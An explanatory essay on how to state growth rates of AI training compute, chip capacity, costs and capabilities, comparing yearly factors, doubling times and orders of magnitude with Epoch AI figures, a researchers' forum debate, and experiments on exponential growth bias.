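# How to communicate the growth of AI compute, cost and capability to non-experts

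## What is growing in AI, and the ways of saying how fast

Developers use more computation for each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and spend more money on it, and the systems score higher on tests. Researchers express these growth rates as percentages, yearly multiples, doubling times or powers of ten. The forms are mathematically interchangeable, but readers without technical training do not always understand them the same way. This is a practical problem for anyone who has to explain AI trends to the public or to a government.

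Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has a public dashboard called *Trends in AI* that lets readers switch between ways of stating a growth rate. The same trend in the computation used to train leading language models can be shown as 5x growth a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

### Compute, cost and capability

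"Compute" is the calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. One way to track compute is by training run, the process that produces a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, its language model of May 2020, and about 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The largest run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's total, a little over five years later. Epoch AI puts the growth trend at 5x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

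Any such rate depends on which models are counted. In 2024 Epoch AI fitted several trends to one database. The training compute of notable language models (those with many citations, record test results, historical importance or wide use) had grown 9.5x a year since June 2017. For frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest by training compute at their release, it had grown 4.2x a year since 2018. Epoch AI explains that language models started small and grew quickly at first partly because they were catching up with the rest of the field, which they did around 2020. It recommended 4–5x a year as the summary. A journalist who used the 9.5x figure would have quoted a careful source correctly but overstated how fast the largest models were growing.

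The other way to track compute is to measure how much calculation the world's AI chips could do if they were all running. This total can grow at a different pace from the compute used to train individual models, because a company can train one very large model without changing the world's total much.

Cost is harder to talk about, since the word can mean total spending, which is rising, or the price of a given amount of performance, which is falling. According to the dashboard, the cost of training rises 3.5x a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in 2023. But Epoch AI also finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. So "AI is getting more expensive" and "AI is getting cheaper" are both true, and a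 growth rate for "cost" means little unless the writer says which one it describes. The falling price also explains why compute grows faster than budgets. If training compute grows 5x a year and training costs grow 3.5x, each dollar must buy about 1.4 times as much compute as a year earlier.

The third kind of quantity is capability, or what the systems can do, which in practice means test results. Some are percentages of questions answered correctly. Others are constructed scales, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The ECI is a single score for each model, which Epoch AI estimates from many tests. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The dashboard gives growth in the ECI only in points a year, not as a multiple or a doubling time.

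### What one compute figure counts

The current figure for chips comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, where Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported on 29 October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5x a year. Nearly every term in that claim needs explaining.

"New" means that the figure counts only chips sold in each quarter, not those already in place. "Computing capacity" is measured in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on that measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance can fall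 short of them. "Global" covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. The figure counts chips that makers have delivered, some of which data centres may not yet have installed and switched on.

The figure therefore reflects growth in both the number of chips and their quality. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) separates these two factors for a related quantity, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers. It attributes growth of 2.5x a year to 1.6x more chips multiplied by 1.6x more performance per chip. A headline saying "2.5 times as many chips a year" would greatly overstate the growth in the number of chips.

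An older, higher Epoch AI figure for the growth of chip sales is still in circulation. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and got 3.3x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Most of the difference seems to come from the trend window, the period of data used to fit the rate. Quarterly additions grew roughly 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy hardware after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The older figure includes that surge because its window starts in 2022, while the newer figure's window starts in 2024. Neither figure is a mistake, but readers need to know which dates each one covers.

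Epoch AI introduced the January figure as growth in "total available computing capacity", but fitted it to sales. The two grow by the same factor only when growth has been steady for some time. After sales growth slows, the total keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because new chips still add a lot of capacity relative to the existing stock. Epoch AI has estimated a tripling of the global stock, compared with 2.5x for sales.

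### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at A and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches A × gᵗ after t years. Exponential growth can be slow. A savings account at 2% annual interest grows exponentially and takes 35 years to double.

In everyday speech "exponential" has come to mean "very fast", which is easily confused in discussions of AI with its mathematical meaning, growth by the same factor in each period. A quantity that starts at 1 and gains 1 every year doubles in its first year, but its growth is linear because it adds the same amount each year, which is a smaller and smaller factor. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows exponentially, multiplying by 1.4 each year, is smaller than the first for five years. After six years it is larger (7.5 against 7), and it stays larger.

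Real data never follow a constant factor exactly, so the usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the observations. The slope of the line is the growth rate. A line that fits one period well may not fit the next. In 2024, Epoch AI tested alternatives to a simple exponential. None fit reliably better for notable models, but for frontier models, a trend that slowed around 2018 fit clearly better. The size of the slowdown depended on whether the data included two game-playing systems from DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Estimated recent growth was 3.3x a year with them and 4.2x without them.

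A fitted rate can also hide very uneven growth. The fitted rate for chip performance per dollar is 49% a year, but hardly any buyer in the years it covers saw performance per dollar improve by that much from one year to the next. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

### Converting one form into another

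Call the growth factor g, so that "3.3x a year" means g = 3.3. The other forms follow from it:

- percentage growth = (g − 1) × 100
- doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log g
- orders of magnitude a year = log₁₀ g

A doubling time of T months converts back to a yearly multiplier of g = 2^(12/T), and m orders of magnitude a year converts back to g = 10ᵐ. In the other direction, growth of 3.3x a year is an increase of 230%, because 3.3 − 1 = 2.3. It is also 0.52 orders of magnitude a year, which is the base-10 logarithm of 3.3. Dividing the logarithm of 2, 0.30, by 0.52 gives a doubling time of 0.58 years, or about seven months.

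| Growth factor | Percentage growth | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x a year | 40% | 24.7 months | 0.15 |
| 2.5x a year | 150% | 9.1 months | 0.40 |
| 3.3x a year | 230% | 7.0 months | 0.52 |
| 5x a year | 400% | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10x a year | 900% | 3.6 months | 1.00 |

The 2.5x row is the current rate for chip sales, and the 5x row is the current rate for frontier training runs. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which fits the 3.3x row. The 1.4x row is close to the rate for chip performance per dollar.

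The percentage column is the easiest to get wrong. Growth of 3.3x a year is growth of 230%, because the percentage measures only the increase. "Grew 330%" would mean 4.3x. Small rates are hard to confuse this way, since 1.02x is clearly not 102% growth, but AI growth rates are large enough that both readings look plausible. For a falling quantity, the same formula gives a halving time, with the yearly factor of decline in place of g.

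### Linear and logarithmic axes

Anyone drawing a graph faces a similar choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so exponential growth appears as a curve that bends upward. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a larger growth factor.

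The three training runs above show how much the choice of scale matters. On a linear chart 10 centimetres tall, with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-4 is 4 millimetres above the bottom and GPT-3 is less than a tenth of a millimetre above it, too little to see. On a logarithmic chart of the same height, running from 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP, GPT-3 is at about 1 centimetre, GPT-4 at 6 and Grok 4 at 9. All three are now visible, but a reader who assumes that height is proportional to compute will think Grok 4 used about one and a half times as much as GPT-4, when it used an estimated 24 times as much.

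### What a reader may want to do with the number

People who look up a growth rate usually have a use for it, and the best measure may differ from one use to another.

Many people want to project a level, such as the size of the biggest training run in three years. This means multiplying by the growth rate repeatedly, so small differences in the rate compound quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI checked its own trend by projecting from GPT-3 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Growth of 4x a year gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of 5x gave 3 × 10²⁵, while the estimate for GPT-4 itself was 2 × 10²⁵. Before rounding, the two projections differed by almost a factor of two after less than three years.

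A doubling time makes it easier to estimate when growth will reach a given threshold. The dashboard for November 2026 lists the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 3 million, one doubling away, around June 2027. That estimate takes a few seconds of mental arithmetic, but most people would need a calculator to make it from "3.3x a year". The construction plans that Epoch AI had gathered by June 2026 give a later date, November 2027, for the first site above 3 million.

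Two growth rates can be compared in several correct ways that give different answers, so a writer can pick the one that suits their argument. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6x in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips had grown 2.6x. The ratio of the multiples is 1.8. In percentages, the rates are 360% and 160%, a ratio of 2.25. The doubling times are about 5.5 and 8.7 months, which means agent capacity grew 1.6 times as fast.

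The last use is judging whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. This is often what a policymaker most wants to know, but it is the hardest to support with data, because it requires two growth rates, each estimated from a shorter period. The fall in the growth of chip sales from roughly 6x a year to 2.5x is large enough to see however growth is expressed. It is much less clear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some sign that it has, but the change is not statistically significant, and it may be only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in the sales figures.

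## The arithmetic case for and against each measure

In 2023 the staff of Epoch AI spent months arguing over how to report growth rates. That September its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Jaime Sevilla's Quick takes*, that he favoured orders of magnitude per year, which he admitted was an unusual choice. He called doubling times, which had become the standard in AI forecasting, "a terrible metric" because they make simple calculations hard, though he granted that policymakers and researchers know them and find them intuitive.

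### Combining growth rates

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys, so a reader who knows how fast those two are growing should be able to work out how fast compute is growing. In Sevilla's example, spending doubles every 0.6 years and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Compute must double in less than 0.6 years, because FLOP per dollar is growing as well as spending, so adding or averaging the two doubling times gives the wrong answer.

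The correct way to combine two doubling times is to convert each to doublings a year and add them. Spending doubles every 0.6 years, or 1.67 times a year, and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or 0.40 times a year. Compute therefore doubles 2.07 times a year, or once every 1 ÷ 2.07 = 0.48 years. Few people can do that in their heads. In orders of magnitude, the two rates are 0.50 and 0.12 a year, which add up to 0.62. As growth factors, they are 3.2x and 1.3x a year, which multiply to 4.2x.

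| Measure | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Compute | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 0.6 years | 2.5 years | 0.48 years | Add the reciprocals, then invert |
| Orders of magnitude a year | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 | Add |
| Growth factor | 3.2x | 1.3x | 4.2x | Multiply |
| Percentage growth | 217% | 32% | 319% | Convert to factors, then multiply |

Sevilla did not say where he got his numbers, but they match an earlier Epoch AI report, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* (2023). It estimated that the cost of training runs had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every 0.6 years, and assumed that chip performance per dollar grew by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every 2.5 years. The arithmetic still works with the rates on Epoch AI's current dashboard. Multiplying 3.5x a year for training costs by 1.49x for chip performance per dollar gives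 5.2x, close to the measured 5x for training compute, even though the three trends cover different years.

Sevilla counted it in favour of percentages that they add up too, as economists add growth rates of 2% and 3%. But he noted that this fails for rates above 100%, which are common in AI. The reason is a term that the addition leaves out. If one quantity grows by a fraction a and another by b, their product grows by a factor of

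(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab.

For growth of 2% and 3%, the last term, ab, is 0.06 of a percentage point, which is small enough to ignore. In Sevilla's example, 217% and 32% add up to 249%, but compute grows 319%, and the ab term accounts for the 70-point difference.

Percentages also give a rise and its reversal different sizes, so a quantity that grows 400% returns to its starting value after falling 80%. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia showed in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (1980) that the logarithm of the ratio between two values is the only measure of relative change that both adds up over successive changes and gives a rise and its reversal the same size with opposite signs. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) traces that measure back to 1879. Orders of magnitude are this logarithm taken to base 10.

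The gap between adding percentages and multiplying factors widens when there are more than two components. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* splits the growth of frontier training runs into faster chips (1.41x a year), more chips (1.69x) and longer training (1.53x). The percentages add up to 163%, but the factors multiply to 3.6x, which is growth of about 265%. (Epoch AI's direct estimate of compute growth for these runs is higher, 4.2x, because Epoch AI does not have data on every component for every model.) Orders of magnitude also show how much of the growth each component explains. The three rates are 0.15, 0.23 and 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, so the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the total. Epoch AI also uses logarithms to calculate its published shares.

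### How long until a threshold

Sevilla also argued that measuring growth in orders of magnitude per year makes it easier to estimate how long training runs will take to reach a much larger size, a calculation he often does in his head. In his example, runs start at 10²⁵ FLOP and the threshold is 10³⁰. The exponents differ by five, so runs growing by one order of magnitude a year reach the threshold in five years. Someone with only a doubling time would first have to work out that a factor of 100,000 is 16.6 doublings.

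The example uses "effective" FLOP, meaning compute adjusted for better training methods. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result counts as a doubling of effective compute. Sevilla named three sources of growth, "hardware increases, investment and algorithmic improvements", and gave them rates of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, for a total of 1.0. He wrote that if investment suddenly stopped growing, the pace would halve and the crossing would take ten years.

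That conclusion does not follow from the rates in the order he gave them. With investment at 0.1, stopping it would leave 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, and the crossing would take about 5.6 years. The pace halves only if investment is 0.5, which is also the spending rate in his first example, so he seems to have listed the numbers in a different order from the names. The method is sound, and the error is easy to find because the rates add.

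The same calculation can also start from Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would be 2,000 times as large, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows 5x a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, a run would reach that size in spring 2030, 4.7 years after Grok 4's release in July 2025. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as chip performance per dollar improved, by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, and reaching 10³⁰ FLOP would take about 19 years. These estimates count raw FLOP, so they exclude gains from better algorithms.

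Forecasting with doubling times can be about as quick as with orders of magnitude. A forecaster who remembers that eleven doublings make a 2,048-fold increase can multiply 11 by 5.2 months to get 57 months, or 4.8 years. Orders of magnitude are easier mainly because researchers already write FLOP totals as powers of ten, so a forecaster can find the size of the gap by subtracting the exponents.

### Replies to Sevilla

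Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered the same day. Sevilla had criticized Christiano's definition of "slow takeoff", a gradual transformation of the economy by AI, in a footnote, in large part because it uses doubling times. Christiano said he would probably defend the definition, but he agreed that change per unit of time adds up better than time per unit of change, and that percentages work badly once growth passes 50% a year.

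He weakly preferred doublings a year. One doubling a year is already fast growth, so the unit is a natural size, and English has a word for doubling but none for growing by an order of magnitude. He also thought the arithmetic was easier. Sevilla's first example becomes 1.67 + 0.40 = 2.07 doublings a year, and the answer doesn't have to be converted back into a doubling time. But he allowed that people might find tens so much more intuitive than twos that orders of magnitude would be the better choice, especially for policymakers.

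Doublings and orders of magnitude are the same measure in different units. One order of magnitude is 3.32 doublings, so anything that adds in one also adds in the other. The practical difference is that growth of 1.4x to 10x a year, which covers most trends in AI compute, is 0.5 to 3.3 doublings a year but only 0.15 to 1.0 orders of magnitude.

Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research consultancy Arb, objected to fractional orders of magnitude (OOMs). He said very few people would correctly interpret a recent Epoch AI headline that gave a growth rate as "0.1 OOMs", which means growth of about 26%, but they would do much better with "2 OOMs". Half an order of magnitude is even harder to interpret, because readers may expect it to mean 5x, half of ten, when it means 3.2x.

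Leech suggested giving a yearly factor together with a factor for a longer period, such as "1.4x per year, or 28x per decade". With the second factor, readers don't have to do the compounding themselves. A decade is too long for the fastest trends, because 5x a year becomes a factor of almost 10 million over ten years, and a few years of data cannot support that projection. Over three years, 5x a year becomes 125x. Epoch AI's dashboard now does something similar for past growth, giving 5x a year for training compute and a total increase of roughly 10,000x since 2020.

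Sevilla replied that the dashboard already used yearly factors by default. He accepted that the public would understand them better, but he preferred orders of magnitude for mental arithmetic because adding is easier than multiplying. He also worried that "100 times the compute" suggests a model 100 times better, a claim that depends on how one measures capability. Even so, he thought factors were better than doubling times.

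Nobody in the thread cited an experiment to support their claims about readers. Sevilla wrote that policymakers struggle with orders of magnitude and that some people had taken his "200% growth" to mean a doubling, but he was reporting his own conversations. The calculations show only which measure is convenient for the person doing them, so the experiments on doubling times are a better guide to which one readers will understand.

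### What Epoch AI publishes now

Epoch AI's headlines changed along with its dashboard, from orders of magnitude to factors. In January 2023, Epoch AI summarised the growth of training costs as about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) instead gave a factor, 2.4x a year, for the most compute-intensive models. Sevilla made the same switch. His report with Edu Roldán, which the host introduces in the AXRP podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), is titled "Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year".

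Epoch AI's dashboard, *Machine Learning Trends*, has continued to include doubling times. The June 2024 version let readers choose how to display growth. Its text gave growth factors for training compute and costs, but doubling times for chip speed (2.3 years) and memory capacity (four years). The current version still offers that choice and puts the growth factor first.

Epoch AI still mixes doubling times with annual growth factors in its recent headlines. According to three headlines on its page about AI scaling, new computing capacity "is doubling every 9 months", Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year, and the record for a single data centre "has doubled every 7 months". As annual growth factors, these are 2.5x, 4x and 3.3x, so Anthropic's spending is growing fastest, but a reader has to convert at least one of the figures to see that.

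Researchers also use different units, which makes their estimates hard to compare. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to train a language model. Epoch AI gave a halving time of eight months, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed 4x a year, and a group of academics estimated 3x a year. The last two convert to halving times of 6 and 7½ months, so the three estimates are much more alike than they first appear.

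### Converting an interval

When an estimated growth rate is converted to a doubling time, both ends of its confidence interval have to be converted too. Epoch AI's older estimate for chip sales was 3.3x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Growth of 2.7x a year gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, and 4.1x gives 5.9 months, so the low end of the growth rate becomes the high end of the doubling time. Epoch AI rounds the result to 7 months, with an interval of 6 to 8.

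The choice of measure also affects how symmetric the interval is. In orders of magnitude, it runs from 0.43 to 0.61 and is almost symmetric around the central value of 0.52, as expected, because Epoch AI derived it from the uncertainty in the slope of a line fitted to logarithms. As a factor, the interval extends 0.8 above the central value and 0.6 below. As a doubling time, it extends 1.4 months towards slower growth and 1.1 months towards faster growth.

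These differences are small when growth is fast and well measured, but they become serious when the confidence interval gets close to zero growth. Epoch AI's decomposition of training compute includes hardware utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Among the 22 models with data, utilisation grew about 1.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. The middle value gives a doubling time of 7.3 years, and the fast end gives 3.8 years. At the slow end, utilisation never doubles, so the interval for the doubling time has no finite upper limit.

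If the slow end of the interval were below 1.0x, the interval would be even harder to express in doubling times. At 0.95x a year the quantity would halve every 13.5 years, so the interval would have to include both very long doubling times and very long halving times. As a growth factor, it would just be "0.95x to 1.2x" a year. Sevilla recalled that Epoch AI's staff once thought some of their results had to be wrong because the doubling times ranged from days to years. They eventually worked out that doubling times are very sensitive to noise in the data.

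Converting an average growth rate into a doubling time gives a different answer from averaging the doubling times. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The average rate is 0.25, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. The doubling times for the two rates are 3.0 and 0.75 years, and their average is 1.9 years. Medians do not have this problem when there is a single middle value, because conversion leaves that value in the middle.

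Using orders of magnitude does not remove the lopsidedness from every forecast, because turning a growth rate into a date requires dividing by the rate, whichever measure is used. The 2023 report on training costs estimated when the compute for a single training run would cost more than $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. Its best guess was 2040, with an interval from 2033 to 2062. The estimate started from $380 million in 2025 and assumed growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the width in the dates comes from uncertainty about the starting cost, but the long tail comes mostly from dividing by the growth rate: the gap of 2.8 orders of magnitude takes 14 years to close at 0.2 a year, 9 years at 0.3 and 28 years at 0.1.

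### When the doubling time changes

The number of doublings in a year is 12 divided by the doubling time in months, so a one-month fall in the doubling time has a larger effect when the doubling time is already short. A fall from 7 months to 6 raises the growth factor from 3.3x to 4x a year, an increase of about a fifth. A fall from 4 months to 3 doubles it, from 8x to 16x. Over three years, the first change makes total growth about 1.8 times as large, and the second makes it 8 times as large.

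| Doubling time | Growth factor | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x a year | 35x |
| 6 months | 4x a year | 64x |
| 4 months | 8x a year | 512x |
| 3 months | 16x a year | 4,096x |

Cutting the doubling time from seven months to six raises growth from 0.52 to 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, while cutting it from four months to three raises growth from 0.90 to 1.20. Someone who sees only the doubling times could easily think the two accelerations are equal, since each cut is one month.

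Rounding a doubling time to the nearest month matters more for fast trends. "Seven months" can mean 6.5 to 7.5 months, or growth of 3.6x to 3.0x a year, which is a smaller range than the confidence interval for chip sales. "Three months" can mean 2.5 to 3.5 months, or 28x to 11x a year, so a doubling time that short needs a decimal place.

As growth slows, the same increase in doubling time corresponds to a smaller drop in the annual growth rate. When growth in chip sales fell from roughly 6x a year to 2.5x, the doubling time lengthened by about four and a half months, from 4.6 months to 9.1. If it lengthened by the same amount again, growth would fall from 2.5x to about 1.8x a year.

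## Experiments comparing growth rates with doubling times

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people judge exponential growth. They give participants a growth rate or a short series of numbers and ask how large the quantity will become. Most participants guess far too low, an error researchers call exponential growth bias. In an experiment that directly compared doubling times with percentage growth rates, people who saw a doubling time made this error less often.

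### Models of exponential growth bias

The first published experiment was Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). Participants saw a series of pollution figures that grew by a constant factor and continued it by intuition. A simple formula described their answers well. With a starting value A and a growth factor g, the true size after t years is A × gᵗ, but participants answered as if it were

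α × A × g^(βt).

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the exponent, and α is a small upward correction. Someone with no bias has α = β = 1. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that β in the 1975 experiment was typically below 0.2, and α was 1 or a little more. With β at 0.2 and α at 1, a person would expect a quantity that doubles every year to grow 4x in ten years, when it would really grow 1,024x. The paper also reports that people extrapolated no better when they saw more data points, so a longer list of past AI training runs would probably not help readers guess the size of the next one.

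Economists later adapted this work to loans and savings. Stango and Zinman (2009) kept β and dropped α. They defined the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", a definition that *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the 2022 plan for a systematic review, adopts. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, took the idea of linearising literally. In their model, a person's estimate is a weighted average of the true exponential and a straight line that repeats the first year's increase every year:

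w × A × gᵗ + (1 − w) × A × (1 + (g − 1)t).

A person with w = 1 always estimates growth correctly, and a person with w = 0 thinks that all growth is linear. Levy and Tasoff measured the bias in a representative sample of the US population, rewarding participants for accuracy, and estimated that about a third of people had w = 0.

The two economic models differ most over long periods. A quantity that doubles every year for 20 years grows about a millionfold. Someone halfway to full bias in Stango and Zinman's model (β = 0.5) expects 1,024x, which is too low by a factor of about 1,000. Someone halfway in Levy and Tasoff's model (w = 0.5) expects roughly 524,000x, which is too low by a factor of two, and the error would stay close to a factor of two however long the growth continued. Both models summarise people's answers and are not meant to describe how people arrive at them.

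Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 experiment "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers cite it more and more without noticing the flaws. He faults the design and argues that the experimenters themselves underestimated exponential growth, the same mistake they were studying. But he thinks their conclusion was right, and later experiments on loans, savings and epidemics also found the bias. The fitted value of β is less secure because it depends on the design Hamann criticises. It is safer to treat "below 0.2" as a sign that the error can be very large than as a measurement of its size.

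### The Swiss experiment

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested whether it makes a difference to describe growth with doubling times instead of growth rates. They ran an online experiment on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops because of COVID-19. The 459 participants were students at Swiss universities, none studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each received 10 Swiss francs regardless of their answers. Schonger and Sele wanted to measure intuition, so they asked participants not to use calculators.

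All participants read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some read that cases would grow by 26% a day, and others that cases would double every 3 days, which is the same rate. Each participant also answered questions about slower growth, described as 9% a day or doubling every 8 days, and about the benefit of public health measures that would reduce growth from the faster rate to the slower one.

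Schonger and Sele also varied the question. Half the participants estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the other half estimated how long the country would take to reach 1 million cases. Combined with the two measures, this made four groups of 111 to 116 people. The table gives each group's median answer, followed by the share of people who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it. When the question asked how long growth would take, people underestimated growth if they gave too long a time.

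| Question | Correct answer | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to 1 million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
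| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

For the number of cases under fast growth, the median answer was 17 times as high when people saw a doubling time as when they saw a growth rate, but still only about a quarter of the correct number. The correct number was 974 doubled ten times. The median answer was equivalent to just under four doublings among people who saw "26% per day" and eight among people who saw "every 3 days".

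A likely reason for the difference is that growth rates require harder arithmetic. To project growth of 26% a day over 30 days, a person has to multiply by 1.26 thirty times, which almost nobody can do mentally. An easy shortcut is to multiply the percentage by the number of days, which gives growth of 780%, or about 8,600 cases. The median of 15,000 is closer to that than to a million. With a doubling time of three days, a person only has to divide 30 by 3 and then double ten times, which many people can do, although they may lose count or stop early.

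Errors were smaller when growth was slow. The correct answer was about 13,000 cases, and the median answer was 5,000 with a growth rate and 15,000 with a doubling time. The slight overestimate probably came from rounding, because 30 days contain 3.75 doublings of 8 days, and rounding that to four gives 15,600 cases. Doubling times therefore helped even when the period did not divide evenly into doublings.

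None of the models above fits these medians with a single level of bias. For people who saw growth rates, Stango and Zinman's β would have to be 0.39 for fast growth and 0.63 for slow growth, and Levy and Tasoff's w would have to be 0.006 and 0.15 respectively. The bias therefore looks more like something that gets worse as the calculation gets harder than like a fixed trait of a person. If so, the choice of measure can matter, because it changes how hard the calculation is.

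### Asking when instead of how much

People did much better at estimating when the disease would reach 1 million cases. Under fast growth, the median answer was the correct 30 days whether people saw a growth rate or a doubling time. Under slow growth, the median was correct only when people saw a doubling time. On the question about time gained, the median was the correct 50 days with a doubling time and 60 days with a growth rate, but this difference was not statistically significant.

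Part of the explanation is that miscounting doublings causes a proportionally smaller error in the estimated time than in the estimated number of cases. Going from 974 cases to 1 million takes almost exactly ten doublings, or 30 days at the fast rate and 80 at the slow one. Someone who counts only nine doublings at the fast rate is off by three days out of 30, while the same mistake halves their estimate of the number of cases.

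Asking for a date also seems to have changed how people reasoned, as well as how much their errors mattered. If the people who saw "26% per day" and were asked for a date had misjudged growth as badly as the median estimate of cases implies (a β of 0.39), they would have expected 1 million cases after about 76 days. Their median answer was 30 days. One plausible reason is that the question mentions 1 million cases. People who estimated the number of cases had to come up with a number that large themselves, and a million may have seemed absurd when the starting point was 974. The others only had to give a number of days, and most of the plausible answers lie between a week and a few months.

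The answer of 30 days may also have been a lucky guess, because a month is an obvious round number. The slow-growth answers are evidence against this for doubling times, since few people would pick 80 days without working it out, but guessing is harder to rule out for growth rates.

A correct median also does not mean that most people were correct. Schonger and Sele counted people as biased only if they underestimated growth or the benefit of slowing it. Of the people who saw growth rates, 44% underestimated the time gained, but the median estimate was ten days too high, so many must have overestimated it. With dates, people's errors fell on both sides of the truth. This is an improvement for a government trying to inform the public as a whole, but it is less useful to a single reader who has to make a decision.

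An older experiment also found that people judge growth better when they do not have to produce a very large number. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, gave participants falling series to continue instead of rising ones. An inverse statistic falls as the original quantity grows, as square kilometres per person does when people per square kilometre rises. Participants made considerably smaller errors with falling series, both in numbers and in graphs. With numbers, about a quarter extrapolated correctly. Timmers and Wagenaar concluded that rising series are too hard for nearly everyone, while falling series are easy enough to show differences in ability.

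Many AI forecasts can be stated as dates. If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, a writer could say that the largest training run will be 125 times as large in three years, or that it will reach 100 times today's size in a little under three years. The Swiss results suggest that readers who have to make such an estimate themselves will do better with the second form. The results do not show which form readers understand better when the writer gives them the answer, because Schonger and Sele never told participants the answer.

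### Estimating the effect of a slowdown

Participants did worst at estimating the effect of a change in the growth rate, which policymakers often need to know. Slowing the disease from the fast rate to the slow rate would have avoided about 985,000 cases. The median estimate was 8,600 with growth rates, where 94% of people answered too low, and 82,000 with doubling times, where 87% did. The difference between those percentages was not statistically significant, although the medians differed clearly.

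The number of cases avoided is the number under fast growth minus the number under slow growth. Every participant estimated all three numbers, so Schonger and Sele could check whether the answers were consistent. Among participants who answered the question about the slowdown first, 66% of those who saw growth rates and 76% of those who saw doubling times gave a number of avoided cases smaller than the difference between their other two estimates, so they underestimated the slowdown's effect even by their own estimates of growth.

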